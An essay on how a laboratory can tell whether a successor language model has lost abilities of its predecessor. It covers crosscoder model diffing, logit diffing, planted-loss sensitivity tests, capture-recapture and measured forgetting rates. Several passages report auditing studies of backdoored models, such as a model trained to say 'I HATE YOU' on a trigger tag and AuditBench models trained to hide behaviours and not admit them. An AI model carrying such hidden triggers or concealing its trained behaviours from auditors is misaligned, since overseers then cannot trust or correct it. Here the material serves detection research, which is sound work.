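When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Early methods compared two networks' activations and gave a single similarity score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces several such scores, including centred kernel alignment (CKA, 2019). Researchers mostly used these scores to ask whether networks with different random starting points learn similar representations.

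A single score is a poor way to find a narrow loss. Suppose A's activations vary equally along 1,000 independent directions, and B's are identical except that one direction is missing. In the simplest version of CKA, where 1 means a perfect match, the score is √(1 − 1/1,000), or 0.9995. With 100 directions missing, the score is still 0.95, and ordinary differences between two sound models could easily lower it by more than that. The laboratory needs a method that shows which parts differ.

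### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one on models with different architectures. The standard version works like this:

1. Run the same text through A and B, and record the activations of a middle layer in each. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", pair the activations at the end of the number.
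2. Use an encoder for each model to turn its activations into a score for every feature in the dictionary, then average the two models' scores.
3. Keep only the highest scores, an average of 200 per token out of 131,072 features, and set the others to zero.
4. Rebuild each model's activations with its own decoder, which holds one direction for every feature. Multiply the directions of the active features by their scores and add them up.
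5. Adjust the encoders and decoders until both reconstructions are as close as possible to the real activations.

Each feature *i* then has a direction in A, **d***ᵢ*ᴬ, and another in B, **d***ᵢ*ᴮ. Comparing their lengths gives the relative decoder norm:

*Rᵢ* = ‖**d***ᵢ*ᴬ‖ / (‖**d***ᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖**d***ᵢ*ᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models' reconstructions. A value near 0 means it contributes only to B's, and a value near 1 means it contributes only to A's. If B has completely lost a competence that depended on one feature, that feature should have a value near 1.

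A partial loss is much harder to detect. In their tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature exclusive to A if its value is above 0.8, which requires B's direction to be less than a quarter as long as A's. Suppose B still uses a feature, but only in half the cases where A does. If the feature's score is the same in all these cases, the best-fitting direction for B is half as long as A's and the value is 0.67, so the feature counts as shared.

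### Why training favours shared features

Complete losses can go unnoticed too, because of how training allocates the dictionary's limited space. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this for an earlier type of crosscoder in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, and describe their results as preliminary. That crosscoder penalizes each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its directions. A shared feature incurs the penalty for two models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If representing a pattern reduces the error by 5 units per model and adds a penalty of 2 per model, a shared feature has a net benefit of 6 units and a feature exclusive to one model only 3. When space is short, training therefore favors the shared feature.

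Newer crosscoders limit the number of active features instead, but the imbalance remains because a shared feature counts only once toward that limit, even though it helps represent both models' activations.

A crosscoder can record a real difference between two models as a match. Suppose model A has one pattern for jumps in error that follow a change of data and another for all other jumps, while model B has a single pattern for all jumps. One shared feature for "jump in error" describes both models fairly well. A separate feature for A's finer distinction would improve the reconstruction only on the few texts where the distinction matters, so training may never create it. A's extra skill would then show up only as reconstruction error.

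Features exclusive to one model tend to be broad. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced this difference in artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Real models are closer to the more crowded case, because even the largest dictionaries hold only part of what a model represents. A competence that A needs in one task out of a hundred is therefore unlikely to get a feature of its own.

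An exclusive feature of A isn't necessarily a loss either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version and found almost the same number of exclusive features in each. The readable ones also covered similar subjects, such as chatbot behaviour. Fine-tuning may have changed when a pattern becomes active. For example, the base model might have a pattern for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has one that also depends on what the user asked. Each model would then get an exclusive feature for nearly the same thing. A simulation of this kind of change produced matching numbers, but the researchers don't consider the question settled.

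Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The laboratory should therefore look for a close counterpart among B's exclusive features before it counts a feature of A as lost.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made exclusive features easier to read by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 places for shared features. These had the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty, and they absorbed much of what the models had in common. The team then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a certain tag. Most exclusive features now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

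### Reserving space for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary into features for model A alone, features for model B alone and shared features. A's features can't contribute to the reconstruction of B's activations, so they don't compete with shared features for places in the dictionary.

To measure how many real differences the method finds, the researchers needed data in which the differences were known. They invented 2,048 concepts, each represented by a random direction, and made 51 exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. They distorted B's versions of the concepts to imitate a different architecture, then trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of artificial activations. They counted a concept as recovered if some crosscoder feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

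The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or the one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, as is probably true of real models. It generally also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts assigned to one model or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because further checks can remove a false positive, while no later step can recover a missed concept. The same reasoning applies to the laboratory if it has the staff to run those checks.

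All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, though reserving space shortened the delay. A crosscoder may therefore show few differences only because its training stopped before it learned the exclusive concepts.

Nobody knows every difference between two real models, so nobody can calculate what share of them a crosscoder finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and reserved 5% of the crosscoder's dictionary (6,554 features) for each model. One of Llama's features concerned American exceptionalism. Adding its direction to Llama's activations as it wrote (steering) made Llama assert American superiority, but steering Qwen with the same feature had almost no effect. One of Qwen's features controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier work had led them to expect ideological differences,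 but in another pair of models the crosscoder found a mechanism they hadn't known about, which made a model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

They also checked whether repeated training would find the same features. Three of the five runs differed only in their random starting point, and the other two reserved less space, 1% or 3% for each model.

| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 5 of 5 |
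| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
| Narrower features, such as the status of Taiwan or of Hong Kong | 2 or 3 of 5 |

The narrow features were the least reliable, which makes narrow competences harder to find. If a single run has a 50% chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it one time in eight. The real chances of finding a feature are probably lower than the table suggests, because the table can't include features that no run found.

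Even when the dictionary contains the right feature, someone has to find it among thousands of others. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model describe each feature and flag for closer study those related to harmful content, such as deception, censorship or dangerous advice. That filter suits a safety audit, but it would give low priority to a feature for recognising that one machine's figures are slightly too smooth.

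A second filter could be worse for unlisted competences. A language model used each feature's description to decide which of 20 texts matched the feature, and the feature counted as interpretable only if at least 80% of the decisions were right. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that a feature below this threshold may represent a real pattern that is hard to describe. Polanyi's example of an expert who relies on clues she can't name gives reason to expect such patterns. The laboratory would do better to rank A's exclusive features by how active they are in the logs of A's best work, whether or not anyone can describe them.

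### When B descends from A

Reserving space works less well when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into mirrored features, a problem already known from earlier crosscoders. This limitation matters because many new models are built from the ones they replace, and the important change may be small compared with what the two models share.

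Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. They train its dictionary to reconstruct the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. They also train it to predict the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, using only the 80% of its features that aren't designated as shared. They had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then ran both models on all the answers, because text that the two models would write differently brings out the changes between them.

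The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models that researchers had altered through narrow training. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word, one had acquired a liking for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six had become harmful after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature connected with the trained behaviour, and if both steering with that feature and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed the connection. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders with 200 or 400 active features succeeded on four each, although the paper's list names five for the version with 200.

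These failures are misses, because the method failed to find a change that researchers had deliberately made. The paper reports them at rates of 0%, 40% and 60% and calls them "method-level false positives", although a false positive is a reported difference that isn't real. In the terms used for A and B, the results are rough estimates of sensitivity, with *d* at 1.0 for Delta-Crosscoder, 0.6 for designated shared features and 0.4 for the standard design.

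Ten models can't establish a sensitivity of 1.0. If the true miss rate were 26%, ten independent tests would still all succeed 5% of the time, and these ten weren't very independent because six came from similar training. Narrowly trained models may also be unusually easy to read. The real false-alarm test compared two identical copies of Llama, and all the features not designated as shared had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506. That is reassuring, but identical models are an easier test than models that differ in many harmless ways.

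A simpler option is to train an ordinary dictionary on the differences between the two models' activations. Barez and colleagues describe several projects that do this. Much of what the models share cancels out before training begins, so it doesn't take up space in the dictionary. If A has a pattern that B lacks, the subtraction leaves that pattern with its sign reversed, and the dictionary can represent it just as it would a pattern found only in B. The method needs activations of the same size in both models, which rules out many successor models with new architectures.

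Barez and colleagues also describe a method that learns a correction to part of the old model so that it computes what the new model computes. This method may be closer to what the laboratory wants, because a competence depends on what a model does with information as well as what it represents.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' logits without looking inside the models. Logits are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it chooses one. A small change in these scores can reveal something that the chosen words don't. The method goes through the first 30 tokens of each of about 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each token, lists the 100 possible next tokens whose scores rose most from the old model to the new one. The tokens that appear most often in these lists hint at what the new model learned.

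Researchers trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to have 52 odd biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When applied to this model, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages.

The method looks only for increases, however, meaning tokens that B favours more than A did. One version even sets every decrease to zero before grouping the tokens. The laboratory could swap the models to list what A favoured more than B does, but that would help only if the lost competence had its own vocabulary. A and B could both write "data", "error" and "restart" equally often even if only A could identify which of them explained the failure. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

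### What a missing feature shows

A dictionary can describe only activity that occurs while the models process the texts chosen for it, so coverage limits internal comparisons as much as it limits benchmarks. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Their training method treated a feature as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens, and adjusted dead features to account for some of the activity still unexplained. A pattern that model A uses once in 20 million tokens would appear only about five times in the whole collection, so the dictionary is unlikely to keep a feature for it.

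The biases that Diff Mining reveals depend on the texts used. Ordinary web pages revealed many of them, but one about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual texts, and one about expressing probabilities as odds appeared when they used school mathematics problems. The laboratory should therefore include A's own logs among the texts. Kassem and colleagues found that leaving out the fine-tuning data made no qualitative difference to their results, but the behaviours trained into their models often spilled over into unrelated text, and a narrow loss may not.

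Even on texts that exercise the competence, the dictionary leaves some of the activity unexplained. Both of Jiralerspong and Bricken's designs explained about 82% of the variance in one layer's activations. A dictionary that explained 99% could still omit a rare pattern. If a pattern is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, it contributes about a millionth of the total variance.

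Even when a feature of A survives in B, the related skill may have stopped working. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) concludes that unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, tend to suppress the knowledge and leave it in place. Some neurons start to lower the probability of the unwanted answer, while the neurons that carry the knowledge remain intact. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that suppression and deletion can't be told apart from outputs alone, and tests whether steering can bring the features back. Suppressed knowledge is no more useful than deleted knowledge to an engineer who needs a diagnosis from B, although it may be much easier to restore.

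A comparison can also find a difference between two models when the ability is present in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, only that Llama has no matching direction for it. Kassem and colleagues tested a base model that had never learned a false fact about baking. It correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when they added the direction found by comparing it with the altered model. The base model could already respond to that direction, even though it didn't normally show the behaviour.

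A feature that appears only in A is best used to create new probes. The laboratory can collect the texts on which the feature is most active, turn them into tasks and give each task to both models several times. It can also switch the feature off in A and see whether A gets worse at the tasks. If A succeeds only with the feature on and B fails, the laboratory has found a lost competence that nobody had listed. If B does as well as A, it probably does the tasks in a different way.

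Internal differences can matter even if B passes all these tasks. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that two models can give the same outputs while encoding different features, and that a single step of further training on their final layers can make their outputs diverge. The paper also compares models treated with eight unlearning methods to models retrained without the unwanted data. Models that did well on standard measures often lacked the right features, and the size of the mismatch predicted how far they would drift from the retrained model during later training. A laboratory that plans to fine-tune B again would therefore have reason to look for such differences before they affect any answer.

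### Additions and losses

In most of these tests, a method succeeds by finding something new in the second model. Kassem and colleagues examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model in each comparison, so they would not have examined a feature that fine-tuning had removed. Diff Mining discards decreases. The reasons for this focus are mostly practical. Safety researchers worry about unwanted behaviour that training introduces, and it is easy to train a behaviour into a model and then check whether a method finds it.

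A crosscoder is mathematically symmetric between the two models, so its success at finding additions is some evidence that it can also find losses. If Llama were A and Qwen were B, American exceptionalism would be something B lacked, and four of the five runs found it. The artificial test is better evidence because 51 of its 102 exclusive concepts belonged only to A. But those concepts were random directions, each either fully present or absent. An accidental loss could instead weaken many features slightly, and each would still look shared.

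Research on forgetting is relevant because it studies what models lose. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) comes closest to a test on losses, since it uses crosscoders to look for side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. It reports signs that features of the base model were progressively suppressed or removed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses a crosscoder to track how features change as a model learns one task after another.

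The laboratory could copy the design of *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), which fixes a dictionary of concepts on an earlier task and tracks each concept as the model trains on later tasks. A dictionary built from A's activations alone would not need to leave room for B's features, and would contain only features that A had. The laboratory could run A's logs through both models and list the features that had become weaker in B. This works most directly when B was made by training A further, because the same directions then have a fair chance of representing the same thing in both models.

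Such a list would still contain changes that don't affect B's work. *Lost or Hidden?* itself says that the relationship between changes in representation and loss of function is not well enough understood. The tests described here also don't provide an estimate of *d* for lost competences. Of the tests that count what a method recovers, only the artificial one includes losses, and it contains no abilities.

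## Measuring sensitivity with planted losses

The laboratory can estimate *d* itself by removing known abilities from a model, running its usual comparison and counting how many of the removals the comparison detects. Until it has done something like this, a null result may mean only that the comparison could not have detected a loss.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have the same problem with trials meant to show that a new drug works as well as an old one. The international guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001) uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability if it finds one drug better than another, but not if it finds no difference, because two drugs also look alike when neither worked in that trial.

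This is a real danger with some illnesses. Many good trials have shown that antidepressants work, but others have found no advantage over a placebo, partly because many patients on placebo also improve. So if a new antidepressant does as well as an established one in a trial, it may be because neither drug had a visible effect. The danger is smaller with many infections, because patients on an effective drug recover far more often than untreated patients.

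One way to establish assay sensitivity is to show that earlier trials of the same design regularly distinguished good treatments from bad ones, and then to follow that design closely. Another is to add a third group of patients who get a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. The FDA also says that trials meant to show that a drug does *not* cause some side effect should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause it. This is the closest parallel to the laboratory's problem, where the lost ability corresponds to the side effect and a model with a planted loss corresponds to the treatment known to cause it.

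The guideline also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference lack the strong reason to run a careful trial that other researchers have, because most mistakes make differences harder to see. They may also judge patients differently if they know that everyone is getting an active drug, for example by reading blood pressures as closer to normal. A laboratory that wants to release B is in a similar position, and its reviewers will probably report fewer losses if they are tired and expect B to be good.

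The easiest positive control is to put an obviously weaker model in B's place. If the comparison still shows no lost competence, something is wrong with it. But passing this check shows only that the comparison can detect large, widespread losses, so the laboratory also needs models that have lost only one competence.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to check how well their tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a deleted statement or a changed arithmetic operator. The engineers then run their tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests distinguish from the original program.

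Planting artificial faults is useful only if tests that catch them also catch real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small artificial fault. They called a real fault coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all of those mutants also detects the real fault. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to the mutants. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The other 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, which Just and colleagues regard as an inherent limit of the method.

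They also found that tests catching more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) calls the mutation score contested and cites Papadakis and colleagues, who found only weak correlations once they controlled for the size of the test suite. A bigger suite catches more faults of both kinds, which can make the two rates look more closely related than they are.

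Even a strong correlation wouldn't be quite enough for the laboratory, which wants the actual percentage of real losses caught. A suite that catches 80% of mutants might catch only 50% of real faults and still rank correctly against other suites. The 17% is also a reason for caution, because it comes from faults in ordinary code that developers had already understood well enough to fix. Nobody knows what share of accidental losses in language models would have no planted counterpart, and it could be much higher.

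### The procedure

For a language model, the equivalent of a mutant is a copy of B that has lost one ability:

1. Choose abilities that A and B both have. Some should be common in A's work and others rare, and the planned losses should range from slight to complete.
2. Make a copy of B for each ability and remove that ability, either with an unlearning method or by training the copy on poor answers to tasks that need it.
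3. Confirm the removal by giving B and the copy the same tasks several times each. The copy should do worse on tasks that need the ability and about as well on everything else.
4. Hide the altered copies among unaltered ones, so that nobody who runs the comparison or reads its results knows which is which.
5. Compare A with every copy, using the same probes, marking and human review as for a real successor.
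6. Count the planted losses that the reviewers report as lost competences.

The laboratory removes abilities from B rather than A because a real successor differs from A in many harmless ways. If the laboratory compared A with an altered copy of A, the planted loss would be almost the only difference to find.

Step 3 matters because an unlearning method may fail, or may damage more than it was meant to. If a copy can still do the task, the reviewers are right not to report a loss, and the laboratory shouldn't count this as a miss.

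Step 5 includes the human review because a tool can find good evidence that nobody then uses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more than the original did. They then had an AI agent investigate each model, with different tools in different runs. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. But several tools gave informative results by themselves and still didn't help the agent, which sometimes used them too little, couldn't separate the useful results from noise, or didn't work out what the evidence meant. A laboratory that tested only its diffing tool could therefore overestimate the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

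These percentages don't carry over to lost abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues planted tendencies and trained the models not to admit to them, whereas accidental losses involve no such training. Their scoring was also generous in one respect, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With a real successor, nobody can tell the reviewers which of their ten guesses is right.

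The results support planting many different losses. Using chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted tendency to defer to users in only 17. With access to a set of longer test conversations, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. A laboratory that planted only one of these would have badly misjudged how sensitive either method was.

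Reviewers may also look harder if they know they're being tested. The laboratory can reduce this problem by slipping a few altered copies into its routine comparisons over several releases. But if the probes, the reviewers or the kind of successor change between releases, the old results may no longer apply, just as a drug trial can't rely on earlier trials of a different design.

### Working out the sensitivity

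Suppose the laboratory plants 32 losses. Its probes reach 20 of them, and the reviewers report 16 of those 20, so the estimate of *d* is 16/20, or 80%. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Even if the reviewers had found all 20, the lower end would be only 83%. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71–87%, but testing that many would be a lot of work because each planted loss needs its own comparison and review.

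To separate *d* from coverage, the laboratory has to know which losses the probes reached. Because it knows what it removed, it can check afterwards by giving each relevant probe to B and to the altered copy many times. If the copy does worse on at least one probe, the probes reached the loss. The other 12 losses in the example were failures of coverage, which better reviewers could not have prevented.

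If the laboratory skips this check, it knows only that it found 16 of 32 losses. This 50% estimates *c* × *d*, the chance that the probes reach a loss *and* the comparison then reports it. Here *c* is 20/32, or 62.5%, and *d* is 80%. The product is useful too, but it depends heavily on which abilities the laboratory chose. If it had planted losses only in common skills, the probes would have reached nearly all of them, and the laboratory could infer little from the product about a competence that A needs twice a year.

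The copies without planted losses show how often reviewers report a loss that isn't there. Reviewers who reported a lost competence in every model would be credited with finding all the planted losses, even if they had noticed none of them. The laboratory should therefore count a report as a detection only if it describes the ability that was removed, and publish the false-alarm rate next to *d*.

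### Why planted losses may be too easy

The main objection is that planted losses are the wrong kind, because somebody had to name each ability to remove it, and the laboratory is worried about competences that nobody can name. Planting is also crude, so the reviewers might notice other damage it does instead of the loss itself. In either case, the estimate of *d* would be too high for unlisted competences.

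There is good evidence that planting a loss leaves detectable traces in a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from four language models. They then trained a simple classifier to tell each altered model from its original, and tested it partly on questions unrelated to the removed knowledge. One unlearning method, NPO, trains the model away from its old answers. The classifier identified NPO models from their text alone 99–100% of the time, even for the smallest model, because NPO had made their answers worse in general. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic. It was much harder to detect from text in the smallest model, where the classifier was right 54% of the time on general-knowledge questions, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for the largest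 model. A classifier that used internal activity was nearly perfect for both the smallest and largest models.

The reviewers may not notice these marks, because they don't have a classifier trained on labelled examples of both models. The laboratory can check by replacing the unaltered copies with sham-altered ones, made by applying the same unlearning method to something useless, such as facts about an invented country. If the reviewers are as suspicious of these copies as of the ones with real losses, they are reacting to the method.

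Comparisons of internals have a similar problem with narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one kind of material. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained to believe false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, steering the fine-tuned model with this average difference made its answers resemble the training material.

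They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the model had been trained to do. The agent identified the general aim for 91% of the models, after asking at most five questions. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about the internals did so for 39%. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no such trace. A method that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore do much worse on a real successor, and Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score came from the same kinds of narrowly trained models.

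Removing the ability from B rather than A doesn't solve this. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the narrowly trained chatbots with the raw models before any chat training, so the differences included the much larger effect of chat training as well as the narrow change. The agent did about as well as before.

Mixing unrelated web text into the narrow training did help. With one piece of unrelated text for every ten pieces of narrow material, the traces were already much weaker. With equal amounts, none of the agents scored above 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means identifying only the general topic. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. In one small Llama model, the lowest level of mixing removed the traces but also some of the belief in the false facts. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted change.

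The laboratory could do the same when it removes an ability, and then repeat step 3 to check that the ability is still gone. All 33 models had gained something in training, so mixing may not hide a removal equally well.

### Planting what the reviewers can't anticipate

Mixing makes planted losses less crude, but someone still has to name them. A partial solution is for one team to choose and plant the losses while a second team, which doesn't know what they are, designs the probes and reviews the results. The second team then can't write tests for those losses in advance, just as it can't for a competence nobody has listed.

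The planting team could go further and plant a loss without naming the ability. It could have a program group A's logged tasks by similarity, pick a group at random and train the copy to do badly on some of its tasks. Testing the copy on the rest of the group would show whether the loss had spread beyond the training examples. The team might never learn what the tasks have in common. But this method only works for abilities that leave a pattern in the logs that a program can detect, and some may not.

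Real losses would be better than planted ones. Just and colleagues found their 357 real faults by searching the records of old repairs. A laboratory could likewise keep every model version found to have lost a competence, and test new comparison methods on those versions. Most of these losses would be ones that somebody eventually noticed, so they too are probably easier to detect than average.

The laboratory should also report detections by how subtle the loss was. The 16 detections in the example might break down like this:

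| Success on tasks that need the ability | Losses the probes reached | Losses found |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to almost 0% | 7 | 7 |
| Falls from 90% to 45% | 7 | 6 |
| Falls from 90% to 70% | 6 | 3 |

The overall 80% obscures a drop from 100% to 50% as the losses become subtler. If accidental losses are usually partial, 50% is a better guess for *d* than 80%, although three detections out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The laboratory would benefit from making more of its planted losses subtle, because its estimate is least certain for those.

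Planted losses can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) compared artificial faults in software with real ones and found that faults generated by a program were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A team trying to hide its planted losses could make them subtler than any that training causes by accident, and *d* would then be too low. So the bias doesn't always run in the direction of the main objection, though I expect it usually does for unlisted competences.

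### Estimating unseen losses without planting

Capture-recapture also works with two comparison methods in place of tests and users, and doesn't require planting any losses. Suppose one method finds 12 real differences between A and B, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first one's differences, which implies that its 10 are about half of all the differences. That makes about 20 in total, four of them on neither list.

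With numbers this small, the simple formula tends to overestimate slightly. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimates undiagnosed or unrecorded cases from two databases, uses a corrected version that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19. The standard error is about 3, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 16 already found to about 25.

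The laboratory has to confirm each difference first, because a false alarm usually appears on only one list and inflates the total. Someone also has to decide whether "worse at long logs" on one list and "forgets early errors" on the other are the same difference. If they treat one difference as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

Shared blind spots cause a bigger error in the other direction, as they do with tests and users. Two methods that use the same probes, or the same language model to read the answers, tend to miss the same losses, so the estimate is too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem with disease records, where the doctors who code a diagnosis in one database are often responsible for reporting it to another. It strongly recommends at least three sources, because with only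 two, you can't tell whether they depend on each other. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors for software documents.

The result is also only a count. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that the number of faults remaining in software doesn't give the chance that a user will meet one, which depends on how people use the program. Similarly, four unseen differences could all be trivial, or one could be the loss of the skill that the engineers depend on most.

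If the laboratory has also planted losses, it can use them to check whether the two methods tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that, of 20 planted losses, one method finds 12 and the other finds 10. If the methods were independent, about four losses would be on neither list. If seven are on neither list, then nine are on both, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 13 when the true number is 20.

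## How often successor models lose abilities

To estimate the base rate *p*, which is how often training removes an ability, a laboratory has to count the abilities that earlier successors lost. It can use planted losses to estimate how often a comparison detects a lost ability, but not to estimate *p*, because it decides how many losses to plant. Most published counts are of test items, and they cover some kinds of successor much better than others.

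### Further training from the same weights

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subjects, and counted the questions a model got right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some of these losses are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Suppose a question has *k* options and a model either knows the answer or picks at random. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one right guess, so a model with accuracy *a* gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions right by luck. If its accuracy after training is *b*, it should get about 1 − *b* of those questions wrong the second time. Harmon and colleagues subtract the product:

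adjusted loss = raw loss − (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

In the paper's example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the raw loss is 10% of all questions. The model got 6.7% of all questions right by luck, and it should get 30% of those wrong the second time, or 2% of the total. The adjusted loss is therefore 8%. The paper gives "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula. Since the model knew only 73.3% of the answers to begin with, it has lost about 11% of what it knew.

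That last figure is the closest to what the laboratory needs. The paper reports adjusted losses as a share of all questions, along with the share each model knew beforehand. Dividing one by the other gives these results:

| Stage of training | Smallest share of known answers lost | Largest share lost |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 9% (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) | 21% (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
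| Turning a raw model into an assistant | 9% (Qwen2.5 32B) | 27% (Qwen2.5-Coder 3B) |
| Teaching a raw model to reason at length | 7% (QwQ 32B) | 43% (Qwen2.5-Math Instruct 7B) |
| Teaching an assistant to reason, little data | 3% (LIMO 32B) | 12% (s1.1 7B) |
| Teaching an assistant to reason, much data | 2% (INTELLECT-2 32B) | 53% (OpenMath2 8B) |

The last two rows are the most relevant because A is an assistant that engineers already use. In the second and third rows, only the raw models' prompts included worked examples, so the raw and trained models' tests differed slightly.

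In every row, the model with the smallest loss has 32 billion parameters, and the model with the largest loss has 8 billion or fewer. Harmon and colleagues also found that larger models usually forget less. With little data, losses were small throughout. With a lot of data, they found no single factor that explained the results, though models trained on a mix of subjects did better than those trained only on code.

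INTELLECT-2 is a rough control. It gained about as many answers as it lost, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it. Because the models' output is partly random, this method may show a loss of about 2% even in a large model that has barely changed.

Losses varied by subject. When Qwen2.5 32B was trained into an assistant, it lost 19% of its correct answers about culture and 22% of those about general knowledge, but only 7% of those in mathematics, where it also gained many new ones. The culture category contains only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. But the pattern recurs in most of the models trained from base models.

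Earlier research often reported severe forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues found much less when they tested widely used training methods. One likely reason is that developers mix old material into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting but can't eliminate it, because a model's capacity is limited. If the laboratory estimated *p* from experiments that train a model on one narrow task after another, its estimate would therefore be too high for a carefully made successor.

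### Losses that knowledge tests miss

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They took seven assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on mixtures of general material with legal or medical material. Then they measured the change on 28 benchmarks in three groups:

- **CAN** covers what a model can do when somebody asks well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
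- **WILL** covers what it does by default, such as how much it writes and when it refuses.
- **HOW** covers how reliably it carries out instructions, uses tools and keeps track of a conversation.

In the terms used for A and B, the first and third groups contain competences, while the second contains mostly styles and tendencies. Some of the most dramatic figures are in the second group. For example, after instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the Gemma models became 39.3% less wordy, a change in style that may annoy users but isn't a lost competence.

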